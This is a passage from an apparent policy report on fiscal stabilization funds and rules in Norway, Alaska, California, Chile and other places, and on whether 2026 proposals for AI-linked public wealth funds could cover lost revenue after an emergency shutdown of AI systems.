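| 2000 | 12 | 13 (18 per cent) | 2001–02 |
| 2006 | 8 | 16 (17 per cent) | 2008–09 |
| 2021 | 42 | 45 (21 per cent) | 2022–23 |

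California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) found that major market downturns have cut income tax revenue by 30 per cent for three years, whereas small ones do little lasting harm. One reason revenue stays low is that investors can set losses from the crash against gains in later years, so the tax recovers more slowly than share prices. In May 2026 the office estimated that a repeat of the dot-com crash could cost the state $100 billion.

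Its latest outlook, published on 18 November, forecasts that without a stock market crash, the deficit will be $2 billion in the first budget of the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, and then more than $15 billion a year. Riquelmy's *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting* reports that if share prices peak at the end of 2026 and crash in 2027, the deficit would be about $35 billion in 2028–29 and in each of the next two years. The state's $19.6 billion in reserves would cover less than seven months of the first year's deficit.

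Under the 2014 limit, the state could not spend all of that at once. It could take about $7.5 billion from the Budget Stabilization Account in the first year and $4.5 billion from its smaller reserve. Together, these would cover about a third of the deficit. The constitution also requires the legislature to pass a balanced budget, so California has less freedom than Ireland to borrow the rest. Gabriel Petek, who heads the analyst's office, expects the state would have to make large cuts or raise taxes within a couple of years.

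Petek's office has been too pessimistic before. In November 2025 it suggested that the stock market was overheated and forecast a deficit of $18 billion for the following budget, rising to about $35 billion a year. Share prices kept rising, and a year later the office had cut its estimate of later deficits roughly in half, partly because the legislature had reduced spending and raised some taxes. Legislators who ignored the warning were lucky for a year. But the office has never claimed to know when such a warning will prove right, and a reserve is meant to cover the year when one does.

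The finance department takes the opposite approach. Its January 2026 estimate put the coming deficit at only $3 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out that the figure was this low mainly because it did not allow for the strong risk of a market fall. A forecast that assumes the boom will continue affects the budget in the same way as a reference price that follows the market. Petek recommends planning for an outcome between continued growth and a crash.

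The speed of a market fall is another problem. Ann Hollingshead, who wrote several of the office's reports, notes in Jefferson Public Radio's *California's budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026) that markets fall within hours or days, while the state plans its budget up to 18 months ahead. An order to shut down AI systems could come just as suddenly, and shares in AI companies would probably fall the same day.

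California would at least be able to pay its bills for a while. It can borrow from the cash in its special-purpose accounts, and this *borrowable cash* exceeded $100 billion in 2024, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *State Budget Condition*. The state keeps its reserves in short-term, low-risk assets, so they should not lose value when AI shares do. A sudden shutdown would probably not leave teachers unpaid the next month, so the legislature would have some months to decide what to cut, but the state would have to repay whatever it borrowed.

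### The change that voters approved in 2026

On 3 November 2026 Californians approved another measure called Proposition 2. From the 2027–28 budget year, it raises the limit on the reserve from 10 to 20 per cent of General Fund tax revenue and requires larger deposits when capital gains are unusually high. It also continues the extra debt payments until 2040, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 2* (2026).

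Until now, the constitutional limit on state spending treated deposits as spending. Under the new measure, deposits count towards the limit only when the state withdraws them. This is a sensible change, because the old rule could discourage the state from saving in the years when it had the most to save.

The higher limit will matter less at first because the reserve was expected to be about 7 per cent of tax revenue in mid-2027, well below the old limit. The state had withdrawn money and suspended deposits. None of the changes the analyst's office describes would make it harder to declare a budget emergency.

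The same voters made the higher income tax rates on top earners permanent, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026). The higher rates raise money the state badly needs, but they also make the budget depend more on share prices, and the reserve is meant to protect the budget when share prices fall.

A full reserve of 20 per cent would hold about $45 billion, enough to cover the deficits in the crash scenario for about fifteen months. Reaching that level from $15 billion would take almost eighteen years of base deposits at today's revenue, or about six years like the boom year in the example.

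## What separates the funds that lasted from those that did not

Each of the eight governments in the table entered at least one slump or crisis with substantial savings. Most of the savings that disappeared did so after revenue had recovered, because politicians kept spending the money or stopped replacing it.

| | More saved than borrowed? | Savings available when needed? | How long savings could have covered a complete stop |
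|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Yes, in 2009 and 2020 | Permanently, if the fund held its value |
| Alaska | Yes | Yes, for about four years after 2014 | Almost two years from the budget reserve alone (2026) |
| Ireland | Yes, in recent budgets | Partly: the pension fund had lost about 30 per cent before it rescued the banks | Almost a year and a half, but about five weeks under present law (2026) |
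| California | No | Yes, in 2020 and 2024, but withdrawals continued in a boom | About nine months, counting only the AI boom's share of income tax (2027) |
| Chile | Until 2008, not since | Yes, in 2009 | A little over six months (2025) |
| Russia | Yes by 2006, no in the 2027 budget | Yes, in 2009 and 2016; about half frozen in 2022 | About six months (2026) |
| Nigeria | Until 2008, not since | Yes in 2009, no in 2020 | A little over four months (2008) |
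| Venezuela | Only partly | Partly in 2002, no in 2014 | About seven weeks (end of 2002) |

California has $19.6 billion in reserves, while the AI boom may have added roughly $25 billion a year to its income tax revenue. By law, the state could use only about $12 billion of its reserves in the first year.

Nigeria, Chile and California did not fully rebuild their savings when revenue recovered. The large funds in Norway and Alaska, by contrast, receive oil money every year without a new decision by politicians. Automatic deposits can't fully explain the difference, because Norway's parliament could vote to withdraw the money as fast as it arrives.

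### Comparisons across many countries

Eight governments are too few to show whether funds and rules work in general, so economists have compared dozens of countries with and without them. *From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure* (Sugawara, 2014) covers 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012 and finds that government spending was 13 per cent less volatile in those with a stabilization fund. This is a useful but modest difference. If spending typically differed from its trend by 10 per cent without a fund, it would differ by 8.7 per cent with one.

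Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez (2023), in *Do Sovereign Wealth Funds Reduce Fiscal Policy Pro-cyclicality?*, reached a similar figure using data on 182 countries from 1980 to 2019. They found that government consumption was about 14 per cent less volatile in countries with a stabilization fund than in similar countries without one. Government consumption covers running costs such as salaries but leaves out investment. They measured its volatility after removing the changes that economic growth and a few other factors could explain.

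The same economists also used a second method that first estimates how likely each country was to create a fund. Its result implies that volatility was about 46 per cent lower with a fund. The two estimates differ by a factor of three even though both methods correct for the same problem, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

Coutinho, Georgiou and colleagues (2021), in *Limiting Fiscal Procyclicality*, measured how strongly governments in 84 resource-dependent countries responded to booms they did not cause between 1962 and 2011. To isolate such booms, they used changes in the price of each country's main export. When GDP rose by 1 per cent for this reason, government consumption rose by 2 to 3 per cent. The response was smaller in countries with a fund, but fiscal rules made no detectable difference.

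The economists' finding about funds holds only when the sample includes exporters of oil, gas and coal. Without these countries, they found no clear effect of either funds or rules. Their method is least reliable for these exporters, because higher oil prices can pay for government spending directly, and the spending then raises GDP.

Apeti, Basdevant and Salins (2023), in *Do Fiscal Rules Foster Fiscal Discipline in Resource-Rich Countries?*, are more positive about rules. They studied 57 countries, 28 of them oil exporters, from 1976 to 2021. They found only weak evidence that rules made spending less procyclical, and only among the oil exporters. The evidence on budget balances was stronger. When export prices rise relative to import prices, the budget balance excluding resource revenue and interest tends to worsen the following year. Having a rule offset about nine tenths of this deterioration,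 and the effect was clearest in booms.

A fund's purpose also matters. Among 54 resource funds in 41 countries between 1996 and 2020, stabilization funds were associated with steadier public spending, particularly in well-governed countries, and funds for domestic investment were associated with more investment. Savings funds had no visible effect on national saving, but only Chile and Gabon had suitable funds for that comparison.

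### Rules in Botswana, Mongolia and Timor-Leste

Apeti and colleagues lacked data on whether governments obeyed their rules, so their statistics cover only whether a rule existed. They looked more closely at three countries to learn about compliance.

Botswana, which depends on diamonds, easily kept its public debt below a ceiling of 40 per cent of GDP. But a limit on debt does not stop a government from spending its savings, and Botswana's savings at the central bank fell from 45 per cent of GDP in the 2007–08 budget year to 6 per cent in 2021–22. Botswana also had a guideline meant to keep day-to-day spending within its non-diamond revenue, but the government generally spent more than its rules recommended.

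Mongolia adopted stricter rules in a 2010 law, which limited the structural deficit to 2 per cent of GDP from 2013, with mineral revenue calculated from a sixteen-year average of prices. The long average should have made the reference price hard to inflate. The government met the deficit limit only twice and then postponed it until 2025. Politicians repeatedly changed the debt ceiling, and the central bank and a state development bank spent money outside the budget.

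Timor-Leste copied much of Norway's design. All its petroleum revenue goes into a fund, and the government is supposed to withdraw no more than 3 per cent a year of its petroleum wealth, including the estimated value of oil and gas still in the ground. It may withdraw more if it gives parliament a reason and parliament agrees. Since 2009 it has regularly done so to build infrastructure. The fund still held $19.6 billion in 2021, around eleven times the size of the non-oil economy, but the active oilfields were nearly exhausted.

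The three economists conclude from these cases that even a rule that governments partly ignore brings some discipline. That may be true of Timor-Leste. Botswana is weaker evidence, because steady diamond revenue could have kept its debt low without any rule.

### Why the results conflict

Careful governments are more likely than careless ones to create funds, so steadier spending may have led to the funds rather than resulted from them. In 2003 work cited by Humphreys and Sandbu, Davis and colleagues found that spending in some countries with funds followed resource revenue less closely than elsewhere, but that this was already true before the funds existed.

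The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Russia adopted its strictest rules after low oil prices had drained its savings, and any government that adopts a rule in a crisis may look more disciplined a few years later only because the crisis has ended. To check for such problems, Apeti and colleagues compared spending in the five years before countries adopted rules with spending in countries that did not adopt them, and found no significant difference. Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez matched countries on factors such as income, inflation and democracy, but could not measure trust between rival parties, which may well lead to both a fund and steady spending.

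Coutinho and colleagues measured whether each country had a fund as an average over the whole period, so their result compares countries that had funds for many years with countries that did not. It cannot show whether a government changed its behaviour after creating a fund.

The studies also measure success differently. Most of the procyclical spending that Apeti and colleagues found was investment, which the studies of government consumption leave out. Low volatility is also a strange definition of success for a savings policy, because a government that overspends by the same amount every year meets it, at least until it can no longer borrow.

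Finally, a fund can grow while the state borrows elsewhere, as Ghana's did. Coutinho and colleagues note that strict deposit rules can encourage such borrowing, because the government must fill the fund even when it needs the money for its budget. Statistics that record only whether a fund exists don't show this borrowing or distinguish an almost empty fund from a full one.

These weaknesses probably explain why some older studies found no effect, or found that spending was more volatile in countries with funds. On the fairest reading, funds and rules help a little on average, but that average includes outcomes as different as Norway's and Venezuela's.

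### Why an incumbent spends early

Humphreys and Sandbu attribute the failures to politicians' incentives. In their model, two politicians each favour a different group of voters, and savings can be spent over two periods. A politician who is sure to stay in office spreads the spending fairly evenly. One who may lose office spends more in the first period, because her rival would direct most of the remaining money to the other group.

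A simplified version shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the fund holds 100, each politician cares only about her own group, and a group's benefit in each period is the square root of what it receives. An incumbent certain to stay would spend 50 now and 50 later. With a one-in-four chance of losing office she would spend 64 now, and with an even chance she would spend 80. In the last case, three arrangements compare as follows:

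| Arrangement | Spent now | Left for later | Expected benefit to incumbent's group | Expected benefit to rival's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | 20 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| Spending capped at 50 now | 50 | 50 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| 60 now, equal shares later | 60 | 40 | 12.2 | 4.5 |

The cap protects the savings, but it leaves the incumbent's group worse off, so she has a reason to break it. Both groups would gain if the incumbent spent only 60 and whoever won the next election shared the rest equally. But the rival would have to promise to share the money, and once in office he would do better for his own voters by breaking that promise.

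Humphreys and Sandbu therefore doubt that a spending limit can hold by itself. Politicians keep to it if they lose something by breaking it, or if they expect their rivals to keep to it in turn. Deciding in advance what the savings will pay for also helps.

Governments are tempted to break fiscal rules at fairly predictable times. Ossowski found that limits on spending came under pressure in the boom before 2009, when politicians increasingly believed that high prices would last. Ecuador, Peru and Equatorial Guinea were among the countries that relaxed, ignored or abolished such limits. Limits on the overall deficit were easy to meet in the boom but came under pressure in the slump. The Canadian province of Alberta, for example, suspended its rule in 2010.

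### Laws and vetoes

Legal status alone predicts very little about whether a fiscal rule will last, even though putting a rule into law is the obvious way to deter politicians from breaking it. Norway's guideline has no legal force, while Mongolia's deficit limit was law and Venezuela's constitution required a stabilization fund. Chad passed a law on oil revenue as a condition of World Bank support for its oilfields and pipeline, then changed it when the government wanted more of the money. Humphreys and Sandbu describe how, even before that change, a gap in the law let Chad spend its first oil payments on the military.

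A law protects savings when changing it requires the consent of somebody outside the government who would refuse. Alaska's constitution is the best example, because legislators cannot spend the Permanent Fund's principal without voters' consent. By contrast, Ireland's parliament changed the law banning withdrawals from its pension fund when it wanted to rescue the banks.

Broader evidence also suggests that vetoes help. Humphreys and Sandbu compared yearly changes in oil sales and government consumption across about 90 countries. Where politicians faced few checks on their power, a doubling of oil sales raised government consumption by about 9 per cent. If oil paid for a fifth of that consumption, the government would be spending nearly half of the extra money within a year. In countries with strong checks, consumption hardly responded to changes in oil sales.

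But Alaska's budget reserve shows that adding vetoes may not be enough. Its three-quarters rule is much like one of Humphreys and Sandbu's proposals, and legislators still spent most of the money. As in Nigeria, the politicians who could block withdrawals had too little reason to do so.

Democracy may therefore help or hurt. Among the countries Coutinho and colleagues studied, the more democratic ones had less procyclical governments. But in *Political Economy of Stabilisation Funds*, Bagattini (2011) found that funds did worse in open political systems, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed. The two results use different measures, since Bagattini's also includes revenue and savings. Voters can remove a president who wastes a fund and still reward a governor who demands his state's share of it immediately.

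### Publicity and people who want the fund to survive

Publishing a fund's accounts helps voters punish waste. Every Norwegian budget shows how much oil money the government plans to use. Venezuelans could not see how little cash their government had left.

Publicity has not been enough to protect California's reserve. The state's legislative analysts publish detailed warnings about it, but the legislature still drew on it during a boom. Voters who prefer better services today have no reason to punish politicians for providing them.

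People are more likely to defend savings if they know what they will get from them. Bagattini found that funds do better when the money is reserved for a particular use and worse when politicians have wide discretion. In Chile, the same governments managed two funds under the same fiscal rule. Between the end of 2008 and the end of 2019, the stabilization fund shrank by about 40 per cent, while the Pension Reserve Fund more than quadrupled. Over the next two years, the stabilization fund lost 80 per cent of its value and the pension fund about 30 per cent.

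Comparing the pension fund with a stabilization fund isn't quite fair, because the law required yearly deposits into the pension fund, while a stabilization fund is meant to be spent in a crisis. Still, the dividend seems to have protected Alaska's earnings reserve in much the same way.

Public support can come after a government starts saving, as it did in Chile in 2009. But the government has to survive the protests, and the slump has to arrive while that government can still take credit for the savings. Nigeria's saving also worked well in 2009, but it made no lasting difference.

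### Cases that fit the theory badly

Norway is hard to explain with a theory based on fear of losing office. Its governments change often, usually lack a majority, and could legally spend far more than the guideline allows. The model can still fit if Norwegian parties want broadly similar things. If each politician in the earlier example valued benefits to the other group two thirds as much as benefits to her own, an incumbent with an even chance of losing office would spend 52 now instead of 80.

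The parties may also keep to the rule because they expect to alternate in power. A government that spent the fund could hardly expect the next one to show restraint. Even the Progress Party kept to the guideline in office, which suggests that support for the agreement had spread well beyond the parties that made it. Humphreys and Sandbu doubt that the fund explains Norway's restraint, which they attribute mainly to the country's predictable politics. Nobody knows whether the agreement would survive years of unpopular cuts, because no government has yet needed them to keep to the guideline.

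Hugo Chávez fits the theory in 2002, when he faced a coup and a strike and quickly drew down the stabilization fund. But he did not rebuild it a few years later, when he was much more secure and oil prices were far higher. The theory also has trouble explaining California, where Democrats controlled both the governorship and the legislature and so had little reason to fear that their opponents would soon spend the reserve. Fear of losing power is therefore only part of the explanation. Humphreys and Sandbu also allow that spending can itself win support, and this motive seems to fit both cases better.

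Chile is the most troubling exception, because it had nearly everything a reformer might recommend. It had a fiscal responsibility law, outside experts to set the reference price, published calculations and, from 2019, an independent fiscal council. The rule also had broad political support at first, which Ossowski says helped the government comply until it eased the target late in the boom. Yet the government missed its targets in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

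The theory explains part of this. Presidents choose their own targets, and the main penalty for missing one is having to propose corrections. A president near the end of a term can leave those corrections to a successor, as happened in 2026. But the government missed its 2025 target mainly because tax revenue was low, not because ministers spent the money before losing office. A harsher penalty would not have produced the missing revenue. It might have made ministers more cautious about the forecast, or given them another reason to choose an optimistic one.

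## Proposals for public funds fed by AI wealth

In 2026 politicians and AI companies proposed several public funds that would own shares in AI companies and pass the returns to citizens. Their main aim is to spread the gains from AI, as Alaska's dividend does with oil. None of the proposals includes a reserve for a year in which AI revenue stops, and a fund that owned shares in AI companies would lose much of its value if a government had to shut their systems down.

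### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would give a public fund half of every company whose AI business has annual sales of more than $200 million. The bill covers developers of large AI models, operators of AI data centres, makers of the chips and computers inside them, and builders of advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, calls it savvy to base the threshold on sales rather than profits, because most AI companies are not yet profitable.

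Companies would pay the tax by issuing new shares. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the fund. It would spend no cash, but its existing owners would then own half of the company. If it later gave shares to its staff, it would have to give the fund the same number to keep the fund's stake at half.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They could not own shares in the companies concerned or have worked for one in the previous two years.

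The commissioners would also vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their directors could legally pursue these goals even at the expense of profits.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, minus administrative costs. The money would go to direct payments and to services such as health care, education and housing. Congress would still have to vote for the spending and decide how to divide it.

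Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill, now numbered S. 4825, was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse at the start of January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The $7 trillion estimate

Senator Bernie Sanders's staff estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations". *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, does not list the companies or break down the total. If a half stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total.

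That figure is believable at today's share prices. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value 5 per cent of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion, so a 50 per cent stake in all six would be worth about $8 trillion. The bill would apply only to the AI businesses of some of these companies, but it would also cover other companies. But share prices would probably fall if the bill passed, because investors pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit.

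A payout of 5 per cent would come to $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. The source of the cash is less clear. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to cover the payout. If it sold none, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, because private shareholders would receive the other half. Companies that make no profit can't pay dividends on that scale, so the early payments would depend on large share sales or on a few very profitable companies, such as chipmakers.

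Sanders's office also claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would own half of them, so it would bear half of the loss and the payments to citizens would shrink.

The payments would also shrink fast if the fund lost value, because the bill bases their limit on the fund's average value over one budget year, while Alaska uses a five-year average. If the fund were worth $7 trillion for the first six months of a budget year and then lost 90 per cent of its value, the limit would fall from $350 billion to about $193 billion that year and to $35 billion, or roughly $100 a person, the next.

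Some of the companies are not listed on a stock exchange, and the Treasury would have to revalue their shares only once a year. After a shutdown, the limit could therefore be based for months on prices that nobody would pay anymore.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper in April 2026. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI argued that this would give people who own no investments a stake in AI's growth, according to extracts in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The company did not specify where the fund's money would come from, and proposed that politicians and AI companies work this out together. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes all the paper's ideas as "early and exploratory".

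Gardels notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a method elsewhere. Every year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value. If the fund sold none of them, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half after about 27 years.

By July Altman was discussing a simpler plan with President Donald Trump and his officials, under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would each give the government 5 per cent of their shares. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, citing the Financial Times, valued OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1 to 5 per cent and said talks had gone on for more than a year.

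A 5 per cent payout on $42.6 billion would give each American about $6 a year. The same payout rate on $800 billion of shares from all six companies in Hill and Menke's estimate would give each a little under $120.

### Anthropic's capital accounts

The Sanders bill overstates Anthropic's position by listing it among the companies that have proposed a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes funds with stakes in AI as one of nine kinds of policy that merit study, and only for a future with dramatic job losses. The company added that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

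In its later economic framework, Anthropic (2026) is hardly more committed. It lists AI sovereign wealth funds as a candidate policy for a time when unemployment exceeds historical peaks, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for that situation.

Anthropic currently recommends a capital account for every American, starting with the young and with workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. The federal government already puts money into such accounts for newborns. Anthropic would allow other sources of funding, including shares in AI companies, and would let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house. The company concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

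The accounts wouldn't help a finance minister either, because the money would belong to the account holders. In an emergency withdrawal of AI, people might lose part of their savings while the government lost tax revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have the authority to block dangerous AI systems, but the company's economic framework includes no plan for how using that authority would affect public revenue.

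The company also takes taxes on AI use seriously. Economists have suggested taxing computing power or *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models process. A token tax would raise money sooner than a tax on profits, but it would raise nothing from a system that had been switched off.

### The Trump administration's stakes

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Vice President JD Vance confirmed that Trump liked the idea and said the president preferred "pre-distribution", or giving people assets in advance, to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Artvoice reported that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake by early July.

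Trump had also proposed a general sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Fortune (2026) found little progress on it by the end of July 2026. Instead, government departments have bought stakes in individual companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion, mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. The portfolio has no common withdrawal rule, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations criticizes it for having many dealmakers but no chief investment officer.

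The largest holding is 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for it in August 2025, and its value rose as high as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion within weeks. The stake is still worth far more than the government paid, but a government that had budgeted on the peak value would have lost a third of that amount even without an emergency.

### Plans outside the United States

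Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that he agreed in principle with Sanders's idea and had asked two ministries to study it (Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026)). He has not announced who would pay into the fund, who would receive money or when it might start, according to Lowyat.NET.

Canada is further along with a different kind of fund, the Canada Strong Fund. Bloomberg's *Canada's Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* reports that the government will put in C$25 billion and that the fund may buy shares in Canadian AI companies. The fund will also raise money by selling notes that protect savers against losses. If AI shares collapsed, savers would still be owed their money, and the state would presumably have to pay it.

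South Korea, a large producer of the memory chips used in AI, has a public-private fund of 150 trillion won. It plans to invest more than 10 trillion won in AI and related industries in 2027, according to UA.News' *South Korean fund to invest $7.55 billion in AI sectors*. This investment may well help Korean industry, but it makes the country more dependent on AI rather than building savings for a slump.

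| Plan | What feeds it | What it owns | Who can withdraw money | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | New shares from AI companies | Half of each company | Congress, up to 5 per cent a year | Payments to citizens and public services |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not decided | AI companies and businesses that use AI | Not decided | Payments to citizens |
| Altman's 5 per cent plan | Donated shares | 5 per cent of each company | Not decided | Sharing gains with citizens |
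| Anthropic's accounts | Public money, possibly AI shares | Personal investments | Account holders | Savings, retraining, moving |
| US government stakes | Federal grants and investments | Mainly chip, mineral and quantum companies | No common rule | Industrial policy |
| Canada Strong Fund | Public money and notes sold to savers | Canadian companies and projects | Not announced | Investment |

None of these plans is designed for stabilization. The Sanders bill comes closest to a full set of rules, but it sets aside no reserve, allows no larger withdrawals in a crisis and doesn't say what happens if AI revenue stops. It also forbids using the fund to rescue failing companies. That protects the public from paying for bad investments, but after a shutdown it would also prevent the commissioners from using the fund's other money to keep a company in business until its systems were safe to restart.

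### The argument over public ownership

Supporters of the Sanders bill argue that AI companies built their models from books, code, pictures and conversations that millions of people produced. Sanders concludes that the public should share in the wealth, as it does with oil in Alaska and Norway. Critics can answer that AI companies also have to pay for chips, electricity and researchers, whereas oil is valuable before anyone does anything to it. The oil comparison is therefore a better argument for some public share than for exactly half.

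A better practical reason to own shares is that a shareholder gains as soon as a company's value rises, and an AI company may become worth a trillion dollars years before it pays much tax on profits. Shares would also bring in more if profits grew and wages shrank, and wages now provide much of the tax revenue.

Opponents quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to weaken American companies and drive them abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved its headquarters overseas would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if managers continued to run a substantial business from the United States. But the bill could not stop investors from starting new AI companies in other countries.

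The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries about competition, because government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of rival companies and could lead them to act alike. The bill forbids the commissioners to coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that the ban is enforceable.

The ban could also hinder a shutdown in an emergency. If several companies ran similar dangerous systems, the commissioners might vote to stop them all at once, and a company could challenge those votes as illegal coordination. With exactly half of the votes, the commissioners could block a decision but would need at least one other shareholder's support to force a shutdown. A direct government order under a separate safety law would avoid both problems.

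The 5 per cent plan has critics on the other side. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that the stake is either based on hype or much too small to pay for the damage AI might do, and calls the incentives perverse. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation. This is reasonable, because a government that owns part of a company loses money when it regulates it strictly. The government would have the same incentive under the Sanders bill, where the public stake would be ten times as large.

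Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have long argued for a different approach called *public AI*, in which public institutions build and run AI models. The public would have more control over these models but no large profits to distribute. If a government had to switch one off, it would lose a service rather than a source of revenue, so the effect on its budget would be smaller. The agency that ran the model might still resist the shutdown, and public AI would not replace the taxes paid by private companies.

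### Sharing the gains or insuring against their loss

A fund can share in the growth of AI only by owning something that rises in value with it. To insure against an emergency withdrawal, it needs assets that keep their value when AI companies lose theirs, so the same dollar cannot do both. Suppose AI shares either triple or, after a withdrawal, lose 90 per cent, while short-term government bonds keep their value in both cases. A fund that starts with 100 would end with either 300 or 10 if it held only AI shares, and with 100 in both cases if it held only the bonds.

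| What the fund holds | Value if AI shares triple | Value after an AI withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in AI shares | 300 | 10 |
| 50 in AI shares, 50 in bonds | 200 | 55 |
| 100 in bonds | 100 | 100 |

The fund that does most for citizens in a boom is the clearest case of correlated loss, because it has almost nothing left in the emergency, when the government has also lost its tax revenue from AI. Futurism similarly complains that OpenAI's plan would tie the public's wellbeing to the booms and busts of the technology industry.

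OpenAI's fund would be somewhat safer than the one in the Sanders bill because it could invest in many other companies. But businesses that relied on AI would also suffer in a shutdown, and even a broad portfolio of global shares did badly in the Norwegian oil fund's AI stress test.

A government also could not easily sell its shares just before ordering a withdrawal. It would be trading on secret information, and sales on that scale would alert the market. It might find no buyers for shares in an unlisted company.

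Ownership would also change the politics of suspending AI systems. An AI dividend could protect the systems from suspension, much as Alaska's dividend seems to have protected the earnings reserve. A minister who suspended them would be cutting a payment to every household, perhaps on the basis of evidence that had to stay secret.

At $1,000 a year this pressure might be manageable, especially if the danger was obvious. Wealthy shareholders would lobby against a shutdown with or without the fund, and the Sanders bill would at least put people with a duty to protect public safety on the companies' boards. But Sanders hopes the fund will eventually help guarantee everyone a decent standard of living. If people came to depend on its payments, a withdrawal of AI would take away money they needed for rent and food.

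The government could reduce the conflict by selling some of the shares every year. Hill and Menke criticise Altman's plan because they expect the fund to run out, and they want a permanent one. They calculate that selling a tenth of the original shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years if prices rose by 10 per cent a year. For insurance purposes, running down the shares is an advantage. If they became worthless just after the fifth sale, the government would already have raised about $537 billion and would lose shares worth about $644 billion. The money would help only if the government had put it into safe assets instead of spending it.

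A government could also run two funds, as Chile does. One would own AI shares and pay a dividend, and the other would hold cash and short-term bonds for an emergency. Putting a fifth of the Sanders payout into the second fund would add $70 billion a year but cut each person's payment from about $1,000 to about $800. The government would need some discipline to preserve that money, since politicians could be tempted to spend it on a larger dividend, as in Alaska.

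## Whether a fund could pay for an emergency withdrawal of AI

A fund of moderate size could pay for a pause of several months in AI use, if the government started saving early and kept the money out of AI shares. If revenue from AI ended permanently, the same fund would only give the government time to cut spending or raise other taxes. Some governments could borrow instead, and a government with plenty of money might still refuse to order a withdrawal.

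Nobody seems to have published a plan for a public fund to cover the cost of shutting AI down. There seems to be no official estimate of that cost either, so any calculation has to start from assumed figures.

### A lockbox for displaced workers

Weinberg comes closest to proposing such a fund in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. He wants the government to tax AI use immediately, put the money in a lockbox and decide later exactly how to spend it. He is thinking of people who lose their jobs to AI and may need longer unemployment benefits.

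An emergency fund would also benefit from collecting money early. But displaced workers would have a claim on that money years before any emergency. A government facing high unemployment would have good reason to pay them, so little might be left by the time it had to switch the AI systems off.

Britain and Saudi Arabia are also planning AI-focused wealth funds, according to Fortune. If these funds buy shares in AI companies, they will have the same weakness as the American proposals.

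### Revenue that depends on AI today

Governments do not normally report how much of their revenue comes from AI. In most countries the amount is probably still small, because most taxes fall on wages and purchases. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites 2023 data showing that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. The rest includes taxes on all companies' profits, so taxes on AI profits can make up only part of it. Some of the tax on labour also depends on AI, because AI companies pay high salaries, but a nurse, for example, would still pay income tax after a shutdown.

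That protection would weaken if AI did more of the work and companies kept more of the income as profit. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed taxing automated labour and shifting the tax base from wages towards profits and investment returns, Quartz reported. This may be sensible if wages shrink, but it would also make public revenue more dependent on AI.

Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the AI chips, may already depend on AI more than most countries. The AI boom may account for about a tenth of California's main budget. Britain is probably more typical of large economies, and it has published the most useful figures on what a fall in share prices would cost.

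### What a market crash would cost Britain

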